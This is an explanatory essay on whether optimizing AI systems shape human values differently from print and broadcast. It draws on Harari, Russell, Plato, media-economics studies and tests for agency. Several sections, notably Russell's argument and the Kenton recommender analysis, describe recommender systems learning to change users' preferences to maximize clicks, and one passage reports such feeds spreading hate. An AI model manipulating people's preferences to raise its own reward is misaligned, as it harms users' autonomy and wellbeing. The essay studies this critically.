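# Optimizing agents and passive media as shapers of human values

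## The claim that AI shapes values differently from print and broadcast

People take many of their values from media, including scripture, novels, newspapers, radio, television and, more recently, social media feeds and chatbots. The older sources are mostly passive media, meaning channels whose content does not change in response to its effect on the person receiving it. For example, the last chapter of a printed book is the same whether the first one moved or bored the reader. Many AI systems are instead optimizing systems, in which a training process or a search selects outputs for their effect on some measured quantity, such as clicks. Several writers argue that this makes AI a new kind of influence on what people value.

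The argument concerns both preferences and values, which differ. A preference is what a person tends to choose or like now, while a value is a more lasting commitment by which she judges choices, including her own preferences. Someone who reaches for her phone at dinner prefers to look at it; if she also thinks that a good parent would leave it in a drawer, she is judging that preference by a value. Much of the argument about AI is strictly about preferences. It applies to values only if enough small shifts in what people like eventually change what they think is worth liking, which is plausible but is a further claim.

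### Harari on tools and agents

Yuval Noah Harari makes the broadest version of the claim in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks from the Stone Age onward. He argues that people decided how to use every earlier invention. A bomb does not pick its target, and a gramophone plays music but cannot compose it. AI can process information, make decisions without a person, and produce new ideas, so for Harari it "isn't a tool – it's an agent". He repeatedly compares it with the printing press. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Gardels for the magazine *Noema*, he applies the claim most directly to media, saying that whoever invents a printing press decides what to print, whereas an AI starts to decide which books to print.

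Harari also observes, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it, let alone a new holy book. In a talk at Davos in January 2026, he said that AI can learn and change by itself, and compared it to a knife that decides whether to cut salad or commit murder. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) transcribes the talk.

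So the word "agent" covers selecting, composing, and changing with experience. The last probably matters most for an argument about values. If a program composed and printed a new gospel but never detected how readers responded, the gospel would still be a passive medium by the definition above.

The word also has a much weaker technical sense. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts, and his examples include corporations, nations and thermostats. Nobody fears for their values on account of a thermostat. Calling AI an agent therefore settles little until one knows what the agent's actions are for. (Some scholars deny that the word fits at all and class AI as a cultural technology, nearer to a library than to a person.)

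### Russell on predictable users

Russell's version of the claim is narrower than Harari's and more specific about the mechanism. It concerns recommender systems, software that chooses which existing items to show each user, such as the suggested films on a streaming service. A recommender has an objective, the quantity that its designers train or set it to increase. On social media, the objective is usually some form of engagement, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits.

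Russell made the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage Murray quotes in *Algorithms That Change Us*. Designers typically set these algorithms to maximize click-through, the probability that the user clicks on an item shown. Russell argues that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like to click on. The algorithm can show a more predictable user items that she is more likely to click on, and Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

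A toy case shows why a system that maximizes clicks can benefit from making its users more predictable. Suppose that on any evening a reader is equally likely to want football or politics, and the system cannot tell which. Whatever it shows her gets a click half the time. If months of a lopsided feed turn her into someone who wants politics nine evenings in ten, always showing politics gets a click 90% of the time. The click rate rises because her preferences have become more predictable, even though the system is no better at guessing. The user must also be predictably willing to click, since one who predictably ignores everything produces no clicks.

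A system can be rewarded for a slow change in its user only if it counts later reactions as well as the immediate one. Such a system is called long-horizon, while one that counts only the immediate reaction is called short-sighted, or myopic. A phone app that scores each notification by whether the user taps it at once is short-sighted. It would be long-horizon if it scored the same notification by her visits over the following month.

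Reinforcement learning is a standard way of building systems that count later results. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its choices so as to collect more reward over time, roughly as a puppy that gets a biscuit for sitting comes to sit more often. The objective, in Russell's description, is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

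Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose one item gets one click today and none afterwards, while another gets none today but leads to one click on each of the next three days. The first item scores 1 whatever γ is. The second scores 0 if γ is 0 and about 2.4 (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) if γ is 0.9, so changing γ alone reverses how the two items rank for the same user.

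So far Russell has described an incentive. A system has an incentive to do something when doing it would raise its score, whether or not it has learned to do it. But Russell also says that deployed algorithms did learn it, and in the book he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. He repeated the claim in his BBC Reith Lectures, where, as the New Statesman (2021) quotes him, the algorithms learned to modify "the user's mind" to maximize their own reward. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is a little more careful. It says that such algorithms "will" learn to manipulate people and that the effect "may" be contributing to polarization. For the manipulation, Russell cites a *Wired* article he co-wrote, which is thin support for a factual claim. The claim about the incentive does not depend on whether anyone has observed the mechanism on a real platform, which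 is a question for experiments on real feeds.

An AI system can have an incentive to change people's preferences even if it isn't optimizing for clicks. If its only objective were to satisfy its user, it would score well with a user who had come to want very little. Russell lists as an open problem how to make sure that AI systems have no incentive to change human preferences "in order to make them easier to satisfy".

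Russell says today's content-selection algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent". Harari, by contrast, attributes the gap between AI and earlier tools to AI's capacity to process information and decide independently. On Russell's account, a fairly unintelligent program is enough to create that gap if it counts clicks over a long period and reaches billions of people.

### The argument in steps

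Put together, the two versions yield an argument of this form:

1. A passive medium does not respond to its effect on the person receiving it.
2. An optimizing system selects its outputs by that effect.
3. It makes the selection separately for each person.
4. Therefore its influence on what people value differs in kind from that of a passive medium.

The statement about passive media is true of a printed copy but less obviously true of the press as a business. An editor who sees sales drop after a dull front page prints a livelier one the next day. This is a feedback loop, but it is slow, people make the choices, and every reader gets the same front page. One purpose of the third premise is to mark this difference. It describes personalization, which means changing the output according to information about the individual user.

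The argument has a larger gap just before its conclusion. Selecting outputs for their effect on clicks differs from selecting them for their effect on values. A short-sighted feed may well change its users' tastes over a year. This would be a preference shift, a change in people's preferences caused by the system's output, but the objective would not have rewarded it. Such unrewarded change is usually called drift, and a bookshop window can cause it too. The full conclusion needs an additional premise, that the objective rewards changes in the people themselves. Russell's mechanism, if it works, supplies this premise.

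Some changes in behaviour do not reflect a change in preferences. A man who comes across a cycling channel and then watches every video on it may have liked cycling all along and only now found videos about it.

The conclusion is also more modest than the language usually used to describe it. Harari writes in *Nexus* that human feelings and desires "are hacked and manipulated like never before". This conflates three claims: that the influence works differently, that it is stronger, and that it is worse. To check the first, one looks at how engineers built and trained the system. To check the second, one measures the influence against a baseline, the course that people's preferences would have taken without the system. The third is a moral question, which measurement alone cannot answer.

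Harari's own history shows that a medium can have a strong and terrible influence without adjusting to each reader. Philosophy Now's review, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, recounts his example of the European witch hunts of roughly 1500 to 1700, when the new printing presses flooded the continent with tales of a vast Satanic conspiracy. By contrast, a program that picks each pupil's next arithmetic exercise based on what has helped her so far is both optimizing and personalized, and most parents would welcome it. A shop that tunes its email subject lines to each customer is also optimizing, but may leave almost everyone's tastes unchanged.

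### The precedent in Plato

The contrast between a fixed text and a speaker who adapts already appears in the *Phaedrus*, Plato's dialogue on rhetoric (trans. Harold North Fowler, in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1914). At 275d–e Socrates compares writing to painting. Painted figures look alive but stay silent when questioned, and a written text gives a questioner the same words every time. Socrates adds that a text circulates alike among those who understand it and those who have no interest in it, cannot choose whom to address, and needs its author to defend it when it is abused. Apart from the last complaint, this is close to the definition of a passive medium.

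A little earlier, at 271–272, Socrates sets out what a skilled speaker does instead. He has already compared rhetoric to medicine, where knowing which drugs warm, cool or purge the body does not make a man a physician unless he also knows whom to give them to, when, and how much. To produce conviction in the soul, the speaker must sort souls and speeches into types and work out why a certain type of speech persuades a certain type of person. Then he must recognize his listener's type and know when to be brief, when to appeal to pity and when to keep silent. An engineer could read this as a rough specification for a personalized persuasion system, with an objective, a classification of users, a prediction of how each class responds, and a rule for timing.

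People have tailored what they say to influence their listeners for as long as they have conversed, so if AI differs in kind, it differs from books and broadcasts but not from a good orator. The orator was limited by the labour involved. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Phaedrus calls the art "a great task", and Socrates agrees that it takes long toil. A recommender system does a crude version of the same work for an enormous audience at once.

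Plato also ranks adaptive speech above writing, which Harari's readers might not expect. Socrates calls the living word "better and more powerful" than the written one. In effect, he accepts that adaptive speech is different and stronger, but denies that it is worse. He adds that the speaker must know the truth and should try to please the gods before his fellow men. He scorns the rhetorician Tisias, who taught that a speaker should aim at whatever most people find probable and ignore the truth. Both men think speech should be fitted to the hearer, but they disagree about what it should aim for.

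### Recommenders as the intermediate case

A recommender system falls between the printed book and Plato's speaker because it selects content by its effect and adapts to each user, but writes nothing. Harari applies his claim about agency to such a system in a passage that Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook's Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar* reprints. He contrasts a Buddhist abbot who refused to hand Muslims over to a mob with the anti-Muslim preacher Wirathu, and calls Facebook's algorithms "the kingmakers" in the contest for attention between such figures. He writes that the algorithms could have recommended sermons on compassion or cooking classes, but "decided" to spread hate-filled conspiracy theories.

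A ranking program puts higher-scoring items nearer the top, so "decided" is a loose word for what it does. Still, while people wrote both the sermons and the conspiracy theories, software determined which of them a given user saw first, and no editor approved the choice. Harari names two abilities in *Nexus*, making decisions and creating new ideas, and a recommender has at most the first.

Recommenders are a useful test of the argument because they optimize what users see without writing any of it. If feeds that only rank other people's posts already shift what users want, then a system does not need to write content to have that effect. Recommenders are still limited to existing posts, so the post that would score best may not exist, and the closest available one may fit the user badly. But the system chooses the order, which loosens this limit. Two hundred posts by different strangers,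 in a sequence that no person planned and no other user will see, can together convey something that none of the writers meant. A chatbot is not limited to existing posts, since it can write the missing message itself.

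## How print and broadcast change values

Television that showed every viewer the same programs has changed how many children people have, how they vote, and what behavior they accept from husbands. Economists could measure these effects because signals and cable channels reached some places years before others, which let them compare places that had the programming with places that didn't yet.

The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose that towns A and B each record 12 births a year per hundred women, and a television signal then reaches A but not B. Five years later, the rate has fallen to 10 in A and 11 in B. A's rate would probably have fallen by one without television, as B's did, so the estimated effect of television is the remaining drop of one birth per hundred women. The estimate is wrong if A's rate was already falling faster than B's, or if something else that affects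 births, such as a new clinic, arrived in A along with the signal.

### Soap operas and births in Brazil

Brazil's fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, although no government had tried to lower it. Over the same decades, the network Rede Globo spread its soap operas, or novelas, across the country. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) investigated whether the novelas had contributed to the decline. They coded the leading female characters of 115 novelas that Globo aired between 1965 and 1999. Of those aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one.

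Globo's signal reached 4 of 3,659 census areas in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991, which gave the economists a long series of towns like A and B. An earlier version, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea's *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2008), sets out the equation. In words it is:

birth = β × Globo + controls + area effect + year effect + error

For each woman in each year, "birth" is 1 if she had a baby and 0 if not, and "Globo" is 1 if the signal had reached her area early enough that it could affect that pregnancy. The area effect accounts for permanent differences between areas, and the year effect accounts for the national decline. The controls include her age, the children she already had, her marital status, and her household's wealth and schooling. After these adjustments, β is the change in the probability of a birth associated with having the signal.

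Globo first reached the most developed parts of Brazil, which already had fewer births. The area effect removes that difference in level, but not any difference in trend. However, governments handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which had no obvious link to local birth rates. La Ferrara and colleagues lined up the areas by the year Globo arrived and found that births did not start to fall before that year. Globo's arrival in an area also did not predict fewer births there beforehand.

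Having the signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, which is 5% of the average chance and about the same effect as 1.6 extra years of schooling. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), which quotes these figures from the published paper, attributes about 7% of the very large fall in fertility to television. The effect was stronger among poorer and less educated women. In the 2008 version, it was insignificant below the age of 25 and largest, relative to the average, between 35 and 44, so women seem to have stopped having children sooner rather than started later.

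Most of the evidence indicates that Globo's effect on births came from its stories and not simply from couples spending their evenings watching television, though La Ferrara and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. The rival network SBT, which relied on imported Mexican and American shows, had no significant effect on births where it arrived. Globo's effect was stronger among women close in age to a leading character of that year. Parents also named children after characters. In areas with Globo's signal, there was a 33% chance that the 20 most popular baby names included the name of a main character from that year's novelas, against 8.5% in areas without it.

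La Ferrara (2015), in *Mass Media and Social Change*, writes that Globo was after commercial success and that the social consequences of its novelas were mostly by-products. Several of its writers, in trouble with the military government, did use their plots to promote new values, but family planning was not an explicit theme. The families on screen may have been small partly for practical reasons, since a novela revolves around four or five households and large ones would make the cast unmanageable. If Brazilian women came to want fewer children as a result of watching, this was drift on a national scale. However, the census data covered only births, not how many children women wanted.

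### Attitudes to women in Indian villages

In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) came closer to measuring values, because their survey asked women in rural India for their opinions. According to La Ferrara and colleagues, the survey covered 180 villages between 2001 and 2003, and 21 of them gained cable television in that period. Jensen and Oster compared how women's answers changed in those 21 villages with how they changed in the others.

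NBER's *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* (2007) summarizes research finding that where cable arrived, women reported more autonomy, accepted fewer situations as grounds for wife beating, and were less likely to want their next child to be a boy. Some of the effects were as large as the gap between women whose schooling differed by about five years, and they moved rural attitudes much closer to urban ones. Births also fell, mainly because women spaced them further apart.

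Jensen and Oster argue that the villages were not already changing in different ways before cable arrived. Still, 21 villages is a small sample compared with Brazil's thousands of areas, and a village that gets cable may also be changing in other ways. The women's answers to interviewers may also be misleading, because a woman who has watched a year of urban serials may have learned which answer sounds modern without changing her mind. The fall in births is some evidence against this, since wanting to impress an interviewer would not give a mother a reason to wait longer before her next child.

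### Fox News and the vote

Between October 1996 and November 2000, cable companies in 20% of American towns added a new conservative channel, Fox News. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) uses voting data from 9,256 towns to compare how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without the channel. This comparison would not isolate the channel's effect if cable companies had favoured towns that were already turning Republican, but the channel's spread looked largely haphazard once DellaVigna and Kaplan controlled for the towns' characteristics.

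Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points where the channel was available. They also gained in Senate races, so the effect went beyond opinions of one presidential candidate.

A half-point change across a town implies a larger effect among viewers, because only some residents watched. If 5% of them did, the channel persuaded about one viewer in ten; if 15% did, about one in thirty. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that it persuaded 3% to 28% of viewers, depending on how the audience is measured. That range is too wide to support any precise claim about the power of television.

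People can change how they vote without changing what they value. DellaVigna and Kaplan leave open two explanations for a new channel's effect on voting. Rational voters may have taken the channel's reports at face value until they learned to allow for its slant, in which case the effect would fade. Or the channel may have persuaded people permanently.

### Beliefs, preferences and values

Mass media can carry modern habits into traditional places, as in Brazil and India, but they can also reinforce traditional norms, depending on what they broadcast. *Mass Media and Contraception Use* (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, 2026) reports a field experiment in Burkina Faso in which researchers gave radios to 1,600 women who had had no access to mass media. Half of the women lived in areas where the researchers had randomly selected the local station to air a science-based family planning campaign,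 and the other half heard ordinary programming. Receiving a radio raised contraceptive use by 16% in the campaign areas. Elsewhere, it cut contraceptive use by 14% and reinforced traditional gender norms.

Glennerster and colleagues attribute the campaign's success to a drop in women's belief in misinformation, not to a change in attitudes or preferences. A woman who stops believing a false rumour about the pill may still want the same family she wanted before.

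La Ferrara distinguishes three ways in which media change behaviour: they inform people, alter preferences (often through characters whom viewers imitate), and take up time. She adds that the available data rarely separate the first from the second. In two migration studies she reviews, Albanians who could receive Italian television were more likely to emigrate, while the spread of private television in Indonesia reduced emigration. She suggests that Albanians had expected too little of life abroad and Indonesians too much. If so, television corrected beliefs in both countries without changing people's desire for a better life.

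Of these results, only the Indian answers about wife beating come close to measuring a value rather than a preference. The studies establish that a medium can have large effects on behaviour and reported attitudes without selecting its output based on those effects, but they cannot show whether a feed would have had larger effects.

### How far newspapers follow their readers

The companies behind these channels did pay attention to their audiences, so the word "passive" is not entirely accurate. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) measured how far American daily newspapers follow their readers' politics. They scored each paper by whether its language was closer to that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. One phrase they used was "personal accounts", a favorable term for privatizing part of Social Security, the state pension. Marginal Revolution's *Is "media bias"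 just good business?* (2006) describes how they then compared each paper's slant with political donations from the zip codes it served.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also estimated how strongly readers prefer like-minded news. They used this estimate to calculate each newspaper's most profitable slant, then compared it with the newspaper's actual slant. Newspapers responded strongly to their readers' preferences, which explained roughly 20% of the variation in slant, far more than the owner's identity did. Readers therefore had more influence than the common view of meddling owners suggests, though less than they would if editors printed whatever their market wanted.

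A newspaper that leans right in a conservative town is matching its readers' views, and it would have reason to do so even if it never changed anyone's mind. Choosing articles because they make readers more conservative, and therefore more loyal, would be a different practice. Gentzkow and Shapiro's result is evidence only that newspapers match their readers' views.

### A series written to change its viewers

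Some broadcasters do set out to change people. *MTV Shuga* is a drama series about young people and HIV, made by the MTV Staying Alive Foundation. The foundation wanted to know whether the series was meeting its "educational and behavior change goals", in the words of J-PAL's *Improving youth sexual health through educational entertainment*. (J-PAL is a research network that tests social policies by randomized trial.)

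The third season of *MTV Shuga*, filmed in Nigeria, ran to eight episodes of 22 minutes. In *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change*, Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera randomly assigned young people in Nigerian cities to watch either *Shuga* or a placebo television series. The sample was 4,986 people aged 18 to 25 at 80 screening locations, according to J-PAL's *MTV Shuga*. Because assignment was random, the comparison does not depend on knowing which towns were already changing.

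Eight months later, viewers of *Shuga* were twice as likely to get an HIV test. Their knowledge and attitudes had improved, and sexually transmitted diseases had become less common among the women. The effects were stronger for viewers who said the story had absorbed them. The researchers also tested whether learning about other people's attitudes would strengthen these effects, and found no significant difference.

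*Entertainment, Education, and Attitudes Toward Domestic Violence* (Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco, 2019) reports that men who had watched *Shuga*, a series with a sub-plot about a violent husband, were 21% less likely than the control group to justify domestic violence. Attitudes improved among viewers who remembered the characters in that sub-plot, but not among viewers who identified with them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people take characters as role models, and suggests that nobody yet knows quite why the series changed attitudes.

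Even a producer with a cause has to keep people watching, and La Ferrara's 2015 review includes a small model of the problem. Let e be the educational content of a programme, h the hours that a person spends watching, and T all the time she has. The outcome that the makers care about, Y, is:

Y = m(e) × h + (T − h)

m(e) is the effect of an hour of viewing on that outcome, compared with an hour of anything else. More content raises m but makes the programme less fun, so h falls. Under La Ferrara's assumptions, a little content raises Y because the gain in m outweighs the lost viewing. Past a certain amount of content, h is zero and the message reaches nobody. The best amount is therefore somewhere in between, and a producer who wants to change people must give up some of the message to keep the audience.

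*Shuga*'s makers had an objective, and the trial measured their progress toward it. But the episodes were fixed before anyone in the trial saw them, so the results could help only with later seasons.

### The ratings loop

Commercial television routinely gets a version of this feedback. A network airs a drama, and everyone who tunes in sees the same episode. A measurement firm uses a sample of households to estimate the total audience, perhaps split by age or region. An executive considers that estimate along with costs, advertisers' wishes and her own taste, then renews the drama, moves it to another hour or cancels it. The writers guess what the audience liked and put more of it into the next script.

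This is optimization, done slowly by people using pooled data. (Whether the network as a whole pursues an objective depends on a formal test of agency.) But ratings count viewers and don't measure how watching changed them. If a novela left women wanting fewer children, no executive at Globo would have learned it from the ratings. If a serial gave people a lasting taste for serials, it would have raised the network's ratings for years, and nobody could have traced the rise to that serial.

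An engagement-driven feed runs through similar steps, with differences on four counts:

| | Ratings loop | Engagement feed |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the next choice | Usually days to a year | Often seconds |
| People per decision | The whole audience | One user |
| Who chooses | An editor or executive | Software, for an objective that people set |
| Can everyone see the same message? | Yes | Usually not |

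Delay limits how much a broadcaster can learn from its audience. Globo's 115 novelas took 35 years to air, so a network that learned only from one novela to the next would have had little more than a hundred chances to adjust. By the time the next one was ready, the economy, the rival channel's programs and the weather had also changed, and any of these could explain a better rating. Writers who finish a soap opera while it airs can adjust it sooner, but no faster than people can write and film new episodes. By contrast, a social media feed can record a user's reaction to one post before it picks the next.

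Pooling also limits how well a broadcaster can match characters to viewers. The Brazilian effect was strongest among women close in age to the heroine, but Globo had to choose one age for each heroine, which suited some viewers better than others. A recommender with a large enough stock of stories can show one woman a story with a 25-year-old heroine and show her aunt one with a 40-year-old heroine.

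An editor can also ignore audience figures. She may run a dull report on a water board because she thinks the town should know about it, or drop a popular column because she finds it vile. Engineers also shape feeds, since they choose the objective and can write rules that override it. But they set those rules in advance for millions of choices, while an editor can change a front page she dislikes the night before it is published.

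A broadcast leaves a visible record that everyone shares. Brazil's military censors could block a novela, critics could attack one, and a priest could preach against one to a congregation that had seen the same episode. This openness makes the influence easier to study, though whether it also makes the influence more acceptable is a moral question. La Ferrara and colleagues could code the heroines of 115 novelas decades later because a single list covered what the country had watched, whereas studying a feed would require a separate list for every woman.

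## What it takes for a medium to pursue an objective

A television network that renews its popular dramas and cancels the others seems to be pursuing an audience, while a printed book does not seem to be pursuing anything. These appearances can mislead, because a thing can be very good at producing a result by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water very well, but nobody would say it is trying to.

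### A test for agents

Kenton and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of case by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does in each situation. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and water would flow past it. But a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would probably change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

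Their worked example is a mouse on ice, standing in the middle of three squares. The mouse heads left or right. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up where it was heading, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

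Heading left gives 0.30, so the mouse should go right. If an experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had enough trials to notice will go left. It will also go left if q stays at 0.9 but the ice starts sending it the wrong way three times out of four.

The same kind of experiment can show what the mouse is after. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. In principle, one could test a social media feed the same way. If the feed stopped responding to changes in how its posts affect users' opinions once those opinions no longer affected clicks, then clicks would be its objective and opinions only a means to them.

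Whether a system is an agent sometimes depends on whether one counts the process that made it. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process counts as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the trained policy generally does not because it no longer changes.

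### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) offers an older test that is easier to pass. It describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of nature, for instance to predict that a branch will break under snow. From the design stance, one assumes that the thing works as its makers intended, so a typewriter's bell will ring near the margin. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, ascribes information and goals to it, and works out the most reasonable thing for it to do. Someone playing chess against a computer usually can't follow its program, so she can best predict its move by working out what the best move would be.

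In 1971 Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic and said that predicting a machine's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it does not imply that it really has them. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, goes further and argues that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". He applies the strategy to clams, thermostats, apple trees that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring", and even lightning, which an electrician once told him always wants to find the best way to ground.

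In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett suggests a stricter standard, that ascribing a goal should explain something a physical account would miss. An animal seeks food in many different ways, and a physiological account is unlikely to reveal what those ways have in common, so ascribing a goal to the animal meets the standard. An ordinary thermostat has only one way to warm a room, so ascribing a goal to it explains little that its wiring diagram doesn't.

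Dennett asks how well we can predict a system's behavior by attributing goals to it, while Kenton and colleagues ask in *Discovering Agents* whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Dennett is happy to say that a thermostat believes the room is warm enough, but a thermostat considered alone fails the second test. That test is more useful for studying influence on values because it separates effects that a system would stop producing if they no longer served its objective from effects that it would produce anyway.

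### Six media and what adapts in each

Applying the test to a medium means imagining a change in how its content affects people. Suppose angry political stories now bring readers back, but starting next Monday the same stories put them off politics.

A printed book full of such stories does not change. Its author may write a gentler sequel, or its publisher may cancel the second printing, but in both cases people do the adapting.

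A **ratings-driven broadcaster** also sends out fixed episodes, but after some months of falling ratings, its executives commission fewer angry programs. The company therefore passes the test, with audience size as its objective and its staff doing the adapting. But it passes only for effects that the ratings measure, so by this test Globo was pursuing viewers, and the fall in Brazilian births was incidental.

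A **fixed click predictor** is a program that engineers train once, on old records of which headlines people clicked, and don't update. It keeps ranking angry stories first because they did well in those records. It may still respond to individuals. If its inputs include a reader's recent clicks, someone who stops clicking on politics will see more football. But the rule that turns clicks into recommendations stays the same, just as a thermostat's rule stays the same while the temperature changes. The predictor is therefore not a passive medium, because its output changes with the reader's reactions. It isn't an agent on its own either, because its rule adapted only during training.

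Now suppose the company has the software retrain itself every night on the clicks its own recommendations produced. Within days or weeks, the angry stories drop down the ranking, though no one at the company has noticed the change in readers. The training process adapts the ranking, on a schedule the company set.

Kenton and colleagues analyze a similar recommender. To avoid manipulating users, its designers have it maximize predicted clicks instead of actual ones. An earlier analysis had judged this design safe. But engineers commonly build the prediction model from past user data. If they do, a change in how content alters people's opinions changes the data, and with it the predictions and recommendations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can interpret such a system as influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

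The conclusion holds only for changes of opinion that affect the recorded clicks. If engineers credit each story only with clicks in the first minute, its later effects on readers' opinions are drift that the system doesn't optimize for.

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning can account for those later effects. If angry stories raise today's clicks but reduce visits next month, training with a long enough horizon will steer the recommender away from them. Again, the training process is what adapts, so if the company freezes the policy before release, the released program is as fixed as the click predictor. If the program keeps learning while people use it, the artifact and its training are no longer clearly separate.

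Many of these systems have two parts, a critic that predicts the reward of each possible action and an actor that takes the action the critic rates highest. Neither part seems to be trying to influence anyone, since the critic is scored only on accuracy and the actor only on following the critic. Kenton and colleagues show that treating the critic as the only agent leads to the false conclusion that the whole system isn't trying to affect its environment. A company therefore can't show that its feed isn't trying to influence users by pointing out that one component only predicts and another only sorts.

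A **chatbot** is the hardest case to classify. Its language model first learns to predict text that people have already written, and readers' reactions to the model's answers would not change this stage. Developers then usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. If raters came to dislike flattery, this training would produce a less flattering model. The released model itself does not change until the next round of training.

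But a chatbot can also be told in plain language that the effects of its actions have changed, which Kenton and colleagues mention as an easy way to inform a human agent. If someone asked a chatbot to keep a reader interested and mentioned that angry stories now put her off, it would probably pick different stories. The chatbot itself would then be adapting, toward a goal that came from the request. Models in 2026 also carry out long programming tasks, running their own code and changing their approach when a test fails. The forum post *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* instead argues for treating chatbots as intentional systems because their output closely resembles that of people. This resemblance is weaker evidence of a goal, since the dialogue in a good novel also resembles human speech.

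If one counts the process that created a thing, even a book meets the definition, provided that its author would have written it differently for different readers. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or an objective depends on which variables one includes in the model. Calling a medium "part of an agent" is therefore not very informative. It's more useful to know what adapts, how quickly, and in response to which effects on people.

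### Large models as cultural technologies

Other scholars think the debate about AI agents rests on a mistake. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Cultural technologies such as print and internet search give people access to what others have learned. Social technologies such as markets and elections coordinate people by summarizing what they know and want. A price, for example, is a summary that leaves out most of the detail but lets a buyer act sensibly without knowing how the goods were made.

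On this view, a large model both summarizes an enormous body of human writing and pictures and lets people rework that material, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier applicants who wrote their own.

Farrell and colleagues expect more of an agent. They point to humans and other animals, which perceive a changing world and act on it, build models of it, revise those models with new evidence, and invent new goals. They argue that large models only generate text and images from statistical patterns and that making them bigger won't turn them into agents, though they allow that a future artificial system could have these abilities. They suggest that people mistake chatbots for agents because stories have always conveyed information through invented characters,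 and that chatbots are the successors of "Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit".

Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, puts the case more bluntly than he and his co-authors did in *Science*. He denies that language models have goals even in the way a thermostat does. They are probability models of text, and they respond to a prompt with the sort of text likely to follow it. A prompt to "be an agent" therefore gets the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. He thinks worrying about such models becoming uncontrollable makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogs going feral.

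Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, apply the argument to government. Some enthusiasts expect AI to replace officials by carrying out leaders' orders perfectly. Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials have to choose between goals with no common measure. For example, the Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the 1930s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. Optimization can't settle such a choice, because someone must first decide how much each goal counts. Farrell and Shalizi add that large language models "are not, in fact, optimizers". They distinguish this from training, in which optimizers adjust the models' parameters.

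These writers all allow that AI could have large effects. Print and markets helped transform societies, and Farrell and colleagues say that thinking of AI as a cultural technology increases its potential impact. They worry that models may make culture more uniform, because models are most accurate about whatever is common in their training data. Farrell and Shalizi add that platforms' guesses about which videos people want to see may gradually change how people understand themselves.

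### Margaryan's reply to Harari

In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) disputes Harari's claim that AI is an agent and not a tool. She describes three views of AI, as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool, and defends the last. In her view, an agent acts with forethought and intention, and regulates and reflects on its own conduct, which machines can't currently do. She objects to calling AI a collaborator because it puts people and artifacts on the same level.

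Her objection to the competitor view is partly about power. She writes that it takes agency away from people and gives it to machines or, "more accurately", to those who design and control them. She wants AI to stay a tool that people use for their own purposes. She also warns that people may come to depend on the logic built into their tools and lose some autonomy.

### Where the objective sits

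Much of this disagreement is about the word "agent". A recommender that retrains every night has no forethought and invents no new goals, so Margaryan, and Farrell and colleagues, can consistently deny that it is an agent. The recommender and its training process together still pass the test in *Discovering Agents*. The best definition depends on the question. Margaryan's would help someone decide whether a machine can be a colleague. To predict whether a feed will drift toward whatever keeps people watching, one only needs to know that some part of the system adapts to how long they watch.

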